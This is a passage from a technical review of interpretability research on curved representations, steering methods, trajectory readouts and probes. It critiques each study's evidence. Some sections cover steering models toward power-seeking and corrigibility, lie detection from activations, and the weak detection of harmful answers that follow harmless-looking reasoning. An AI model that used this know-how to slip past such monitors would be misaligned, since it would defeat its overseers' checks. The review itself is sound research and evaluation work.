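plus a sparsity penalty, where 𝒲 stacks all the matrices Wᵢ. An algebraic shortcut avoids building X, which would have millions of entries. The target has a cost, because x and −x produce the same X. The latents can't tell a state from its exact opposite.

Dooms and colleagues compare three versions. In the atomic version, every Wᵢ is the product wwᵀ of a single direction w with itself. The composite version mixes a few such products, and the quadratic version allows any mixture. On the 0.8-billion-parameter Qwen 3.5, the quadratic version reconstructed best and the atomic version worst at every layer tested. This is weak evidence that concepts are curved, because each less restricted version can represent everything the more restricted ones can.

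The shape of the latents also depended on the constraint. Five dimensions captured most composite latents well, while the unrestricted latents spread over many dimensions. When Dooms and colleagues varied the sparsity penalty, individual latents agreed only 15–50% between autoencoders, though the subspaces agreed by more than 90% at similar sparsity levels. A researcher can therefore trust the subspace more than any one latent's shape. The examples, which include a latent for years and one that places "drug" between coffee, smoking and alcohol, are suggestive, but Dooms and colleagues leave causal tests to future work. For now, bilinear autoencoders are best used to propose curves for other methods to test.

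### Steering around the circle

Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) made the most direct comparison of curved and straight paths in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*. They asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as which day comes four days after Monday, and similar questions about months, letters and ages. They took activations from layer 28 of 32, reduced them to 64 principal components, averaged the activations for questions with the same correct answer, and fitted a cubic spline through the averages.

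They fitted a second curve to the model's ordinary outputs. For each correct answer, they averaged the model's probability distributions over the possible answers, with a single extra category for all other tokens. They then took the square roots of the probabilities so that ordinary distances would measure differences between distributions. For weekdays, this curve is also a loop, because the model gives most of its remaining probability to neighbouring days.

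Distances along the two curves had correlations of 0.99 for weekdays, 0.89 for months, and 0.999 for both letters and ages. Straight-line distances between activations gave 0.89 for weekdays, 0.53 for months, 0.71 for letters and 0.36 for ages. The high correlations along the curves are weaker evidence than they look, because both curves use the known order of the values. Distance along any ordered curve grows with the number of steps, so two curves through the same ordered values will usually have correlated distances even if the network doesn't connect them.

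The interventions are better evidence. For every pair of start and end values, Wurgaft and colleagues replaced the activation with 50 successive points along the spline, did the same along the straight line, and averaged the outputs over 16 prompts. Probability moved through the intermediate days in order along the spline, but along the straight line it jumped between days that aren't neighbours. Near the middle of the straight line, unrelated tokens sometimes became more likely than any single day.

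To measure this, they used the Bhattacharyya distance between each output p and the nearest point q on the output curve,

−log Σᵢ √(pᵢqᵢ)

which is zero when the two distributions are identical. They also ran the experiment in reverse. Starting from a path along the output curve, they searched for activations that would produce it, and measured how closely these activations followed the spline. They call the result the pullback path.

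| Task | Output distance, curved path | Output distance, straight path | Fit of pullback path to spline (R²) | Fit of straight path to spline (R²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.34 | 0.93 | 0.77 | 0.42 |
| Months | 0.36 | 1.09 | 0.75 | 0.32 |
| Letters | 2.42 | 6.95 | 0.78 | 0.23 |
| Ages | 5.21 | 13.49 | 0.47 | 0.24 |

The curved path stayed about 2.8 times closer to natural outputs on average. The absolute distances are harder to interpret. If they are averages along the path, as the definition implies, then a distance of 5.21 for ages means an overlap of only about 0.5% with the nearest natural output, which is not close. If they are sums over points, only their ratios are very informative.

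The curve and the straight line begin and end at the same averages, so someone who only wants the model to answer "Thursday" gains nothing from the curve. The curve's advantage is in the intermediate states, which matter for gradual control. Even there, a single straight line is a weak baseline. A chain of straight steps from Monday to Tuesday to Wednesday to Thursday uses the same averages and the same known order as the spline, and on the ideal circle it stays at least 0.90 of the radius from the center. Comparing the curve with one long line therefore doesn't show whether the smooth curve adds anything to knowing the intermediate averages.

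Wurgaft and colleagues also tested surfaces. They gave a language model random walks on a 5 × 5 grid whose points were arbitrary words, and the activations came to reflect the grid. Moving along one coordinate of a fitted surface changed the model's horizontal position on the grid with little effect on its vertical position. In a small video model of a car in a valley, following the curved path moved the car smoothly up the hill, while following the straight path produced blurred frames. The distance correlations for the car (0.99 along the curve and 0.06 in a straight line) are weak evidence, because the experimenters calculated the "behaviour" from distances between activations instead of from the predicted frames.

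In these language tasks, the concept appears directly in the next token, and the experimenters know the order of its values. Concepts like refusal and flattery have no obvious order, and their effects are spread over many tokens. Wurgaft and colleagues leave such concepts to future work.

### Circles made of straight features

A circle in activation space may consist of ordinary linear features. Four directions, pointing up, down, left and right, can reconstruct any point on a flat circle exactly, with at most two active at once. This dictionary of four directions omits only the rule that relates their strengths. So curvature alone doesn't refute the claim that a network builds its activations from one-dimensional features.

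Even the jumps along the straight path may support that claim. Suppose later layers score each day by the dot product of the state with that day's average activation. On a perfect flat circle, the midpoint between Monday and Thursday gives Tuesday and Wednesday scores of about 0.20 each, and Monday and Thursday about 0.05 each. The straight path would then pass through the days in the right order, but with less confidence. If each day instead had a direction perpendicular to all the others, the midpoint would be half Monday and half Thursday, with no Tuesday or Wednesday component, which would produce the jumps that Wurgaft and colleagues observed.

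By the same calculation, a mixture of the two arrangements is enough for Monday and Thursday to win at the midpoint, provided more than about 23% of each average's squared length lies in its own separate direction. This seems plausible at layer 28, which is close to an output layer that has a separate vector for every token. However, the four remaining layers are nonlinear and may contribute too.

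Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, show how separate features can come to form a circle. They recorded which of 10,000 common words appeared in each chunk of Wikipedia text and trained an autoencoder to compress this list into 1,000 numbers. Its reconstruction of word i is

f̂ᵢ = ReLU(|wᵢ|²fᵢ + Σⱼ (wᵢ·wⱼ)fⱼ + bᵢ)

where fⱼ is 1 if word j is present, wⱼ is the vector for that word, the sum runs over all the other words, and ReLU sets negative values to zero. In the usual account of superposition, the middle term is interference that the network must suppress. But when two words often appear together, pointing their vectors in similar directions lets each help to reconstruct the other. January appears more often with February and December than with August, and the twelve month vectors duly formed a circle in their first two principal components.

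A linear decoder still recovered the presence of each month with an R² of 0.98. Two dimensions could hardly hold that much information about twelve separate words, so the month vectors must extend into others, and the circle is only their most visible part. When the autoencoder had more dimensions, the vectors became perpendicular and the circle disappeared. Because the experiment uses a small autoencoder, it shows that correlated features can produce such a circle but doesn't establish that they produce the one in Llama.

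Some circles have a different origin. Prieto and colleagues distinguish features that mark the presence of something, such as the word "January", from features that carry a value, such as the sine of an angle. A circle appeared in a network trained on modular addition, which is clock arithmetic, even though no pair of inputs was correlated. Keeping only the relevant sine and cosine directions preserved 94% accuracy, while removing them reduced it to 3%. The network therefore did compute with the circle, though a linear readout recovers both of its coordinates. Counting forward through the weekdays is also clock arithmetic, so the weekday circle could have either origin.

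Work on dictionaries gives another reason to start with linear features. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) assumes that every activation is a sparse sum of fixed "atomic" directions. It proves that, under certain conditions, larger sparse autoencoders should keep recovering the most common atoms that smaller ones found. In two text-embedding models, about 70% of the directions in a dictionary of 4,096 had a match in every larger dictionary, up to 131,072 directions. Dictionaries trained on different data shared 26–59% of their directions, compared with at most 15% for principal components. These results support the existence of common linear features that don't depend much on dictionary size. They don't establish that every concept is atomic, and a stable set of directions could also lie along a curve. Dooms and colleagues cite work by Bhalla and colleagues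 (2026) in which sparse autoencoders covered manifolds with many separate fragments.

### Curveball steering

Refusal, power-seeking and similar traits have no obvious circle or line of values, but their activations may still be curved. Raval, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Curveball Steering*, try to measure this with a distortion ratio,

R = geodesic distance / Euclidean distance

where the geodesic is the shortest path that stays on the manifold. On the weekday circle, the arc from Monday to Thursday is 2.69 radii long and the straight line is 1.95, so R is about 1.38. On a flat surface R is 1.

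Raval and colleagues trained several variational autoencoders, networks that compress activations into a short code and decode them again. They compared the straight distance between two codes with the length of a geodesic measured through the decoders, instead of measuring the ratio directly between activations. This method can give a large ratio without any curvature. If a decoder multiplies every code by 10, the surface is flat but R is 10. Disagreement among the decoders also lengthens the geodesics. The reported ratios differ between concepts and are often well above 1, but they don't establish how curved the activations are.

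The steering method itself uses polynomial kernel PCA, which finds principal components after implicitly adding products of the coordinates, with

k(x, y) = (x·y + γ)^p

as the similarity between two activations and p equal to 2 or 3. Curveball steering maps the current activation into this larger space, keeps a limited number of components, and moves it in a straight line from one class average towards the other. An approximate inverse then maps the result back. A straight step in the space of products usually becomes a curved step among the activations, and its size and direction depend on the starting point. The method also restores whatever part of the original activation the components failed to capture.

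On artificial data drawn from spheres, Curveball and linear steering performed similarly at low curvature, but Curveball performed much better at high curvature. Results on two real models, with 1 to 4 billion parameters, were more mixed. The first four rows show the increase in the probability of the matching answer, in percentage points. The rest show the increase in a judge's score out of 100.

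| Concept | Llama, Curveball | Llama, linear | Phi, Curveball | Phi, linear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power-seeking | 47 | 16 | 14.9 | 2.9 |
| Wealth-seeking | 28 | 15 | 6.7 | 2.3 |
| Self-awareness | 24 | 14 | 25.4 | 0.6 |
| Corrigibility | 17 | 21 | 93.4 | 2.1 |
| Excitement | 37.9 | 41.4 | 90 | 90 |
| Humour | 28.2 | 54.9 | 75 | 85 |
| Rudeness | 26.1 | 85.7 | 100 | 61 |
| Sadness | 19.5 | 15.4 | 100 | 85 |

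Curveball steering beats linear steering in 10 of the 16 comparisons, loses 5 and ties 1, although Raval and colleagues describe it as consistently better. It wins 7 of the 8 comparisons on multiple-choice questions, but only 3 of the 8 on open-ended writing, where linear steering wins 4.

Linear steering's very small effects on Phi's multiple-choice answers are suspicious, since it raised that model's trait scores by 61 to 90 points. Both methods multiply a direction of length 1 by a strength, but a unit in kernel space isn't the same distance as a unit in activation space. Comparing the methods at strengths that move the activations equally far would show how much of the gap between them comes from strength.

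Raval and colleagues also found that different linear vectors worked best for different clusters of activations. This suggests the simpler alternative of using a separate linear vector for each cluster.

### Curvature is not sensitivity

The fitted curves don't measure how strongly later layers will amplify a push. Suppose the layers after the weekday circle only rotate its plane. The representation is still curved, so the straight path from Monday to Thursday cuts through the circle's interior, but every push keeps its length, so the finite-time Lyapunov exponent is zero and the representation is stable.

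In the tanh map, by contrast, all the states lie on a straight line, so replacing the straight path with a curved one can't help. Yet the effect of a small push still depends heavily on the starting value.

Wurgaft and colleagues do define one geometry that includes sensitivity. Their pullback metric measures a small step δ by the change it causes in the output. In simplified form, its squared length is

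δᵀJᵀgJδ

where J is the Jacobian from the activation to the output and g measures distance between outputs. In the tanh map, the step from −0.01 to 0.01 has a length of 1.92 by this measure, while the step from 0.50 to 0.52 has a length close to zero. Someone who wanted the output to change evenly would need to take very small steps near zero.

The pullback path and the spline match well, but the output may still change unevenly along the spline. Wurgaft and colleagues compared each point with the nearest point on the other path, so two paths with the same shape would match even if the output changed gradually along one and abruptly along the other. To check a fitted curve for sensitivity, a researcher can compute the Jacobian-vector product for the curve's tangent at many points. A sudden rise in the product's magnitude suggests that the path is approaching a basin boundary.

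### Looking for directions among local maps

If the response changes from region to region, it may be more useful to describe what the network does to an activation than where the activation lies. This is the idea behind Walker, Humayun and colleagues (2026), in *The Linear Centroids Hypothesis*. A network built from ReLU units divides its input space into regions. Inside one region, every unit stays either on or off, so the network applies a single affine map,

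f(h) = Ah + c

with a fixed matrix A and a fixed vector c. Other regions have other maps. In a smooth network such as a transformer, the Jacobian gives an approximate version of A around each state.

Comparing whole matrices would be expensive, so Walker and colleagues summarise each map by its centroid,

μ = Jᵀ1

where 1 is a vector of ones. This adds up the rows of the Jacobian, and one backward pass is enough to compute it. The hypothesis is that features correspond to linear directions among these centroids instead of among the activations. Researchers can then train the usual probes and sparse autoencoders on centroids, which take about 10–15% longer to extract.

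Centroids could suit a sensitive network because they change when its local response changes. For five layers of the tanh map, the centroid is the slope, which is about 9.5 at a starting value of 0.01 and less than a millionth at 0.50. A probe on the centroid could therefore detect that one state is much more sensitive than the other. But the slope is also 9.5 at −0.01, so researchers need the activation as well to tell whether the state is positive or negative, which decides the final output.

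The summary also discards much of the information about the map. A matrix that leaves two coordinates unchanged and a matrix that swaps them both have the centroid (1, 1). Rotating the output coordinates would change the centroid, even though the rotated outputs carry the same information.

The best evidence for centroids concerns whether a network uses a feature, which ordinary probes can fail to show. Walker and colleagues coloured images of clothing and varied how closely the colour predicted the type of garment. A linear probe could read the colour from the activations even when it was irrelevant to the task, but could read it from the centroids only to the extent that it was useful.

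Centroids also did well on larger models. In Llama 3.1 8B, Walker and colleagues built mean-difference probes from statements labelled as likely or unlikely text, then tested them on true and false statements. The probes generalised better when they used centroids. In GPT-2 Large, they ranked neurons by how much each changed the centroid. A neuron already known to promote the word "an" ranked above 99.8% of the 5,120 neurons in its layer, which places it in about the top ten.

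These results cover reading concepts and finding influential neurons, but not predicting how the response changes between regions. A centroid is still a derivative, so it describes only the response to very small pushes. The exact affine regions are also far smaller than the stable regions that Janiak and colleagues mapped, so a steering vector can cross many of them. A direct test could apply the same steering vector to states on both sides of a boundary between stable regions, then compare how well linear models predict the outputs from the centroids alone, the activations alone, and both together. The combined model matters because the tanh map shows that each can contain information the other lacks.

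## Reading the path of activations instead of one point

Probes, fitted curves and centroids describe one activation at a time. A trajectory readout is meant to predict a property, such as whether an answer is correct, from a whole sequence of activations.

A path over layers can't contain information that was missing from the input, because the network computes each state from earlier ones, but it can make the input's information easier to read. In the tanh map, a little measurement noise would hide the difference between the starting values 0.01 and −0.01, but not the difference between their outputs after five layers. A probe at the last layer would benefit just as much, so a trajectory readout is only worth the extra work if it beats a probe at the best single layer.

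### Building the readout

A path over layers follows one token position up through the network, while a path over tokens stays at one layer and moves along the text. Only paths over layers have the same number of steps for every input.

Positions then have to line up between examples. For generated text, *The Geometry of Thought* (2026) has the model write its answer, then process the prompt and answer together in a second pass, which gives the states at every position. The path starts at h₀, the state at the last prompt token, and hₜ is the state at the t-th generated token. The model has already processed token t when it computes hₜ, so a monitor meant to predict that token can only use states up to hₜ₋₁. *A Hyperbolicity Atlas of Large Language Model Hidden States* (2026) measures only prompt tokens, because generated answers differ in length and correctness.

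The readout can use the raw states or the displacements between them. Over layers, the displacement is

dₗ = hₗ₊₁ − hₗ

which is exactly what one layer adds to the residual stream. Adding the same vector to every state changes the raw path but not the displacements, so displacements leave out whatever the stream carries forward unchanged. They don't remove word-specific content altogether, because layers also write such content themselves. The displacements also add up to the last state minus h₀. A linear classifier on all the displacements can therefore match any linear classifier on all the raw states, apart from a term that depends only on h₀. Switching to displacements mainly changes which patterns a classifier learns easily.

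A researcher can summarise the path with a few numbers or train a sequence model on it. A common choice of sequence model is an LSTM (long short-term memory network), which processes vectors one at a time and updates an internal memory.

All candidate answers to one question, all paraphrases of one statement and all tokens of one generated text belong on the same side of the split between training and test data. A claim about new contexts also requires testing on held-out prompt templates or datasets.

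### Length, turning and convergence

Path length is the sum of |dₗ| over all layers. Curvature is usually the average angle between consecutive displacements. The convergence index of a group of related inputs is the average distance from members to outsiders minus the average distance between members. Here are three paths in two dimensions, where "cat" and "dog" form the group.

| | "cat" | "dog" | "train" |
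|---|---|---|---|
| Start | (0, 0) | (0, 2) | (0, 1) |
| After layer 1 | (3, 0) | (3, 2) | (3, 1) |
| After layer 2 | (3, 4) | (3, 5) | (6, 1) |
| Path length | 7 | 6 | 6 |
| Turning angle | 90° | 90° | 0° |

The paths for "dog" and "train" are equally long, but only the path for "dog" turns. The convergence index is 1 − 2 = −1 at the start and after layer 1. After layer 2, the animals are 1 apart and on average 4.62 from "train", so the index rises to 4.62 − 1 = 3.62. Doubling every coordinate would double the lengths and the index but would not change the angles.

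Pandey, Singh and Mahdid (2026), in *Trajectory Geometry of Transformer Representations Across Layers*, applied these measures to three models with up to 1.5 billion parameters, using 150 short prompts. They mostly averaged the activations over all tokens of a prompt. The paths of related prompts converged in the middle and late layers. Average curvature was 0.71–0.83 radians (41–48°) for reasoning prompts and 0.27–0.31 radians for small variations in wording. They interpret the higher curvature as a sign of computational complexity.

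The controls rule out less than they seem to. Randomly relabelling the prompts reduced the convergence index to about zero, but this would also happen if the categories differed only in length or shared vocabulary. Shuffling the layers necessarily destroyed the steady rise in convergence, because the index is computed separately at each layer and shuffling only reorders the values. The difference in curvature nearly disappeared in an untrained model, so that difference does depend on training. Several plotting methods gave similar pictures of the paths, but that doesn't test the measurements themselves.

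None of these controls matches prompts by length. Averaging over more tokens cancels more of each token's movement, so a longer prompt could have a different curvature even if its tokens behave the same way. For single-word concepts such as "cat", Pandey and colleagues used the final content token instead of an average, so some comparisons between prompt families may mix two measurements. They also report that the two meanings of an ambiguous word separate with depth, but the plot's caption refers to "mock data", so the experiment needs to be rerun. They describe all their findings as observational.

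### Truth as a Trajectory

The most detailed test of displacements is *Truth as a Trajectory*, by Damirchi, Meza De la Jara and colleagues (2026). They ran each question through a model once for every candidate answer and trained a classifier to recognise the correct one. They first tried fixed summaries of the path, such as its length, curvature and speed |dₗ|. Speed worked best, but no summary consistently matched the model's own accuracy. These scalars discard direction. In the tanh map, for example, the paths from 0.01 and −0.01 both have length 0.95 but end at opposite extremes.

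They then gave an LSTM the displacement vectors themselves. It reads the updates from every layer at the first token, then from every layer at the second token, and so on. With 40 tokens and 32 layers, that makes 1,280 vectors. A linear output layer turns the LSTM's final memory into the probability that the answer is correct.

The linear baseline reads the middle layer at the last token of the answer. Another baseline, the set model, receives the same displacements as the LSTM but transforms each one separately and averages the results, so it ignores their order. The table shows average accuracy in Llama 3.1 8B on eight question sets that the classifiers did not train on.

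| Training set | Linear probe | Set model | LSTM, raw states | LSTM, displacements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 70.49% | 73.17% | 83.62% | 79.31% |
| ARC-Easy | 71.00% | 72.75% | 76.55% | 76.34% |
| OpenBookQA | 65.11% | 72.70% | 69.85% | 76.83% |

Both LSTMs beat the linear probe every time, but the evidence for using displacements instead of raw states is weak. The LSTM given raw states scored 4.3 points higher after training on ARC-Challenge and 0.2 points higher after ARC-Easy, while the one given displacements scored 7 points higher after OpenBookQA. Averaged over the three training sets, displacements lead by only 0.8 points. Damirchi and colleagues suggest that the raw-state LSTM overfitted to OpenBookQA's prompts, which state a relevant fact before each question. This explanation is plausible, but it rests on one dataset.

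Across all eight training sets, the displacement LSTM beat the linear probe by an average of 5.7 points when tested on other datasets. Two test sets, BoolQ (yes/no questions) and StoryCloze (choosing the right ending to a short story), account for 89% of that gain. In the 49 transfers to other test sets, the LSTM gained 0.8 points on average, winning 23 and losing 26, sometimes by more than 13 points. Oddly, an LSTM trained on ARC-Challenge scored 96.9% on BoolQ, while one trained on BoolQ itself scored 85.1%. Someone should check whether the yes/no answer format explains this before concluding that the LSTM detects a general signature of valid reasoning.

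A poor choice of layer for the linear probe does not explain the gains. In a sweep over the second half of the network, the best layer improved the probe's average accuracy by only 1 to 2 points over the middle layer. With only the last token's path through the layers as input, the LSTM achieved 73.7% after training on ARC-Challenge and 76.1% after training on ARC-Easy, so the other tokens added almost nothing for ARC-Easy.

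Order seems to matter, since the LSTM beat the set model by 3.6 to 6.1 points. However, the set model's input doesn't include which layer each update came from. Adding the layer number would show how much of the difference comes from order. A regularised linear classifier on all layers at once would be another useful baseline, because the existing comparison changes both the amount of input and the kind of classifier.

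The toxicity results look similar. Damirchi and colleagues trained classifiers on one collection of toxic text and tested them on another, ToxiGen, where keywords are less useful for detecting toxicity. Displacements beat the linear probe by 5 to 19 points in four models, but they beat raw paths in only three, by 0.4 to 2.2 points. Most of the benefit therefore comes from reading the path with an LSTM, whether the path is raw or expressed as displacements.

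### Trajectories over reasoning tokens

Reasoning models write a chain of thought, often hundreds or thousands of tokens long, before they answer. In *Monitoring the Internal Monologue*, Chrabąszcz, Szymczyk and colleagues (2026) used the prompt and this reasoning to try to predict whether the final response would be harmful or whether a mathematical answer would be wrong. They studied seven models with 4 to 32 billion parameters.

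Their path consists of a probe's scores instead of the activations themselves. At each of about a dozen layers, a small nonlinear network φ transforms every token's activation, and the probe keeps the largest value so far in each coordinate:

uₜ = max over i ≤ t of φ(hᵢ)

A linear readout of uₜ, combined across layers, gives a probability pₜ at each token. The static method uses only the last probability. The trajectory method computes features of the whole sequence of probabilities, such as its mean, slope and largest fall from a peak, and feeds them to a random forest, a classifier built from many decision trees.

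Since both methods use the same probe, a better probe can't explain the difference between them. The forest does have an extra advantage, because it trains on labels for the model's actual behaviour, while the probe learns from existing conversations inserted into a template. The results for harmful responses cover 112 combinations of model, training set and test set:

| AUROC of static method | Combinations | Average change with trajectory | Significantly better | Significantly worse |
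|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 70 | 34 | +21.7 | 30 | 0 |
| 70 to 80 | 29 | +6.8 | 22 | 0 |
| 80 or more | 49 | 0.0 | 17 | 14 |

The trajectory helps most when the static score is poor, partly because weak scores have more room to improve. Some weak scores are also worse than chance. On the Aegis dataset, Gemma-4-12B's static AUROC was 30.7, and a forest trained on Aegis raised it to 93.3. But anyone with the same labels could reverse the static score and get 69.3, so the fairer gain is 24 points rather than 63. A forest trained on a different dataset still achieved 80.2 on Aegis, which is stronger evidence that the path contains useful information.

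A simpler change also brought a large gain. On the main harmfulness test, a probe that read only the last token averaged 72.0, while the same type of probe applied to the average activation scored 91.3. Its scores for individual tokens moved by 0.26 on average from one token to the next, so a single reading was unreliable. (In an earlier version of the study, average pooling scored near chance because 16-bit rounding erased differences of about 1 between class scores in the thousands.)

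In mathematics, training the forest on one of two datasets and testing it on the other gave no gain in either direction for the five Qwen and Llama models. The two Gemma models gained 24 and 57 points on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, where their static scores were weakest. The forests came close to their best performance after only 5% of the reasoning. Most mistakes are unlikely to have happened by then, so the forests may be detecting difficult questions more than errors.

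The most important cases for monitoring are harmful responses that follow harmless-looking reasoning. At thresholds where each method wrongly flagged 5% of safe responses, the static method caught 38.4% of these cases and the trajectory method caught 42.1%. The difference was not statistically significant.

### A factuality direction that rotates across layers

In Gemma, a long conversation can reverse how a factuality direction separates true from false statements. Yang, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Representations in Motion*, looked for a similar change across the layers of one forward pass. They asked Llama 3.1 8B Instruct whether statements were true, instructing it either to answer honestly or to lie. At every layer, they computed the difference between the mean activations for true and false statements under each instruction, then measured the cosine similarity between the two directions.

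The directions were nearly parallel in early layers, began to separate around layer 9, became perpendicular and ended up nearly opposite. Yang and colleagues scored this rotation by taking the largest drop in cosine from any layer in the first half to any layer in the second half. They compared this score with those from randomly shuffled true/false labels.

| Task | Average rotation score | p-value |
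|---|---|---|
| Lying | 1.447 | below 0.0001 |
| Answering from another person's viewpoint | 1.402 | below 0.0001 |
| Agreeing with a user's wrong opinion | 1.162 | 0.632 |
| Known against unknown facts (control) | 0.881 | 0.0003 |

The evidence is good on the lying and spatial viewpoint tasks. On the task of agreeing with a wrong opinion, shuffled labels produced at least as much rotation as the real labels 63% of the time, although the paper describes this task as showing the same pattern as lying. The result on the control task, where no transformation was expected, was statistically significant. Scores like these need a comparison with shuffled labels because the largest of 256 possible drops (16 early layers times 16 late ones) can be large by chance.

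Two fixed linear features could also produce the rotation. Suppose one direction t represents whether the statement is true, and a perpendicular direction a of the same length represents the answer the model is about to give. Under honest instructions, true and false statements differ by αt + βa. When the model lies, its answers swap, so the difference becomes αt − βa. The cosine between these is

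(α² − β²) / (α² + β²)

It is 1 before the network has formed an answer (β = 0), 0 when the two parts are equal, and −0.8 when β is three times α. The measured direction appears to rotate even though t and a stay fixed. On this account, a linear probe trained on both kinds of instruction could still read truth along t in late layers. If that probe failed while a nonlinear one succeeded, that would be evidence against the fixed-feature account. One existing result already fits the account poorly, because the rotation score was still 1.03 under six prompts where the model failed to lie. However, six prompts are few, and chance alone can produce sizeable scores.

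Yang and colleagues also followed individual inputs by projecting each layer's state onto three directions, for truth, the instruction to lie and success at lying. A logistic regression on these paths distinguished honest answers, successful lies and failed lies with 90% accuracy, compared with 33% for guessing. Accuracy fell to 77% on new system prompts, and to 68% when they trained the classifier on explicit instructions to lie and tested it on role-play that only rewarded lying. The paths therefore partly carry over to new wording, but a comparison with the best single layer would show whether the accuracy depends on using the whole path.

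### Lyapunov Probes

Luan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Lyapunov Probes for Hallucination Detection in Large Foundation Models*, try to connect paths to stability. They propose that correct factual answers come from stable regions of activation space, and that false ones arise mainly near unstable boundaries. Their probe V(h, δ) receives activations from three layers and the size δ of a perturbation, and estimates the probability that the model will answer correctly. The training loss is

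prediction error at δ = 0 + λ · average of max(0, ∂V/∂δ)

where λ is a weight and not an exponent. The second term penalises the probe whenever its confidence rises with δ.

This constraint restricts the probe and does not measure the network's stability. The probe receives δ as an input, so it can learn to subtract δ from its score. If s(h) is any ordinary probe score and σ converts scores into probabilities, then V = σ(s(h) − δ) fully satisfies the constraint for any network. In the tanh map, it would satisfy the constraint both at 0.01, where small changes grow, and at 0.50, where they vanish. In dynamical systems theory, a Lyapunov function must decrease as the system moves, so that V(F(h)) < V(h) away from the resting point. The loss does not compare successive layers in this way.

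Luan and colleagues show that their probe's confidence falls smoothly as perturbations grow, from 0.80 to 0.50 in one model, while the confidence of ordinary probes fluctuates. They trained the probe to behave this way, so the smooth decline confirms that the training worked but provides little evidence about the language model.

The method may still detect errors well. Lyapunov Probes beat an ordinary probe in 15 of 16 comparisons on text models, by an average of 2.3 points in area under the precision-recall curve. This score is higher when a probe finds more of the positive cases with fewer false alarms. Removing the constraint lowered the score by 3 to 5 points on one dataset, and using a single layer instead of three lowered it by 2 to 6. Training without perturbed data lowered it by 0.7 and 4.1 points for the two Llama models but raised it slightly for the other two. The constraint may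 therefore work partly as ordinary regularisation, which discourages overfitting.

Probes trained on one set of trivia questions transferred poorly, scoring 5 to 21 points lower on two other datasets than probes trained on those datasets. To test the stability hypothesis directly, a researcher would measure how much pushing the activation changes the answer, and check whether adding that measurement to an ordinary probe improves it. A model can also be stably wrong if the activation lies deep inside the basin of a false answer.

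### Ruling out simpler explanations

Text length alone can make a path look less direct. If T steps have equal length and are all perpendicular to each other, the path length grows with T but the straight-line distance grows only with √T, so the ratio of distance to path length is 0.10 for 100 tokens and 0.05 for 400. Harder problems usually take longer, so their paths look less direct. *Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently* (2026) found this pattern in every model on competitive programming problems. The reasoning models differed from comparable ordinary ones only after the analysis corrected for length. A classifier that uses only text length is therefore an essential baseline.

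Prompt format can change which layers look important. *From Associations to Activations* (2026) compared models' word associations with the similarity of their internal representations of words. The match was best in early to middle layers with prompts about meaning, but peaked in later layers when activations were averaged over many natural contexts. If two classes use different templates, a path classifier may learn to distinguish the templates rather than the classes.

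The residual stream's growth also distorts path length. A state that grows by 8% per layer without changing direction covers 60% of its path in the last 10 of 30 layers. Rescaling every state to length 1 before taking differences removes this effect but also hides real changes in length, so both versions are worth reporting.

Test data can easily leak into path methods because they involve many choices. In an earlier draft, Chrabąszcz and colleagues cross-validated on the test set and kept the best of three classifiers for each combination. Together, these choices reversed the ranking of the static and trajectory methods in their tests of transfer between mathematics datasets. Researchers who use every layer don't have to pick one, but they still choose tokens, features, pooling and classifiers. They should make all those choices on separate validation data.

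Sequence models also have far more parameters than linear probes. The LSTM for Llama 3.1 8B has 4.76 million, while a linear probe on one of that model's activations has about 4,100. Training the same LSTM with the layers in a fixed random order would disrupt the order of the path without changing the number of parameters or the information in the input.

### Testing whether the path causes the behaviour

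A path can predict a behaviour without causing it, because both depend on the same input. An instruction to lie changes thousands of coordinates, and many of those changes may have no effect on the answer.

Yang and colleagues tested this partly with activation patching, which copies activations from one run into another. They replaced the outputs of selected attention heads in honest runs with the heads' average outputs from lying runs. Patching a handful of heads produced most of the change in the answer, and the rotation grew with that change. Patching the same number of random heads had almost no effect. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that this points to a common cause for the rotation and the lie. The heads might change the answer through one route and rotate the factuality direction through another.

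The network's architecture also limits how a path can affect the output, because each layer receives the current states at all positions but not the route by which they arose. If a researcher bends a path for three layers and then restores the original states at every position, the rest of the computation is unchanged, however much the curvature increased. Any causal effect must therefore come from particular states or updates along the path.

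A direct test of the rotation would start with a lying run at a layer where the honest and lying directions are roughly perpendicular. The researcher would rotate each activation in the plane of those two directions, so that the lying direction lines up with the honest one, and then run the remaining layers. If the rotation helps produce the lie, the answers should become more truthful, and they should change much less after equally large rotations in random planes. The researcher could also repeat the head patching while keeping the activation's component in that plane at its honest value. If the model still lies, the heads can produce the lie without the rotation.

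The displacement LSTM needs a similar test. Damirchi and colleagues suggest using its score to find the layers and tokens where a wrong answer departs from a valid path, then intervening there. The researcher should judge the intervention by how it changes the relative probabilities the model gives the answers, because a change in the LSTM's score would only show that the LSTM responds to its input.

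## Fitting a dynamical model to the layers

Instead of predicting a label from a path of activations, a dynamical model predicts the path itself, computing each state from the one before. If a simple model can do this, its fixed points, basins and growth rates may explain how the network reaches its output. The approach comes from research on recurrent neural networks, which read a text one token at a time and update their state with the same map at every step:

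hₜ = F(hₜ₋₁, xₜ)

Here xₜ is the input vector for token t, so the trajectory runs over tokens. Because F never changes and a text can be arbitrarily long, fixed points and attractors have their ordinary meaning.

### Slow points and eigenvalues

The standard analysis has four steps:

1. Set the input to zero and search for states that barely move, by minimising q(h) = |h − F(h, 0)|²/N, where N is the number of units. Start the search from many states that the network visits on real texts.
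2. Near each of these slow points h*, approximate the network by Δhₜ = JΔhₜ₋₁ + Bxₜ. Here Δh is the displacement from h*, and J and B are the Jacobians with respect to the state and the input.
3. Compute the eigenvalues of J. Each step multiplies a displacement along an eigenvector by its eigenvalue λ. If |λ| is below 1, the displacement falls to 37% of its size after τ = 1/|ln|λ|| steps.
4. Compare the predictions of this linear account with the full network.

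In the tanh map, the search finds all three fixed points. Running the map forward would find only the outer two and miss the repelling one at zero, which a researcher most needs to find because it separates the basins.

### The sentiment network's line attractor

The classic example on text is *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics* (2019), in which Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues trained four kinds of recurrent network to tell positive reviews from negative ones. In an LSTM trained on Yelp reviews, they found about 500 slow points, which lay close to a single line. The line pointed in nearly the same direction as the output weights.

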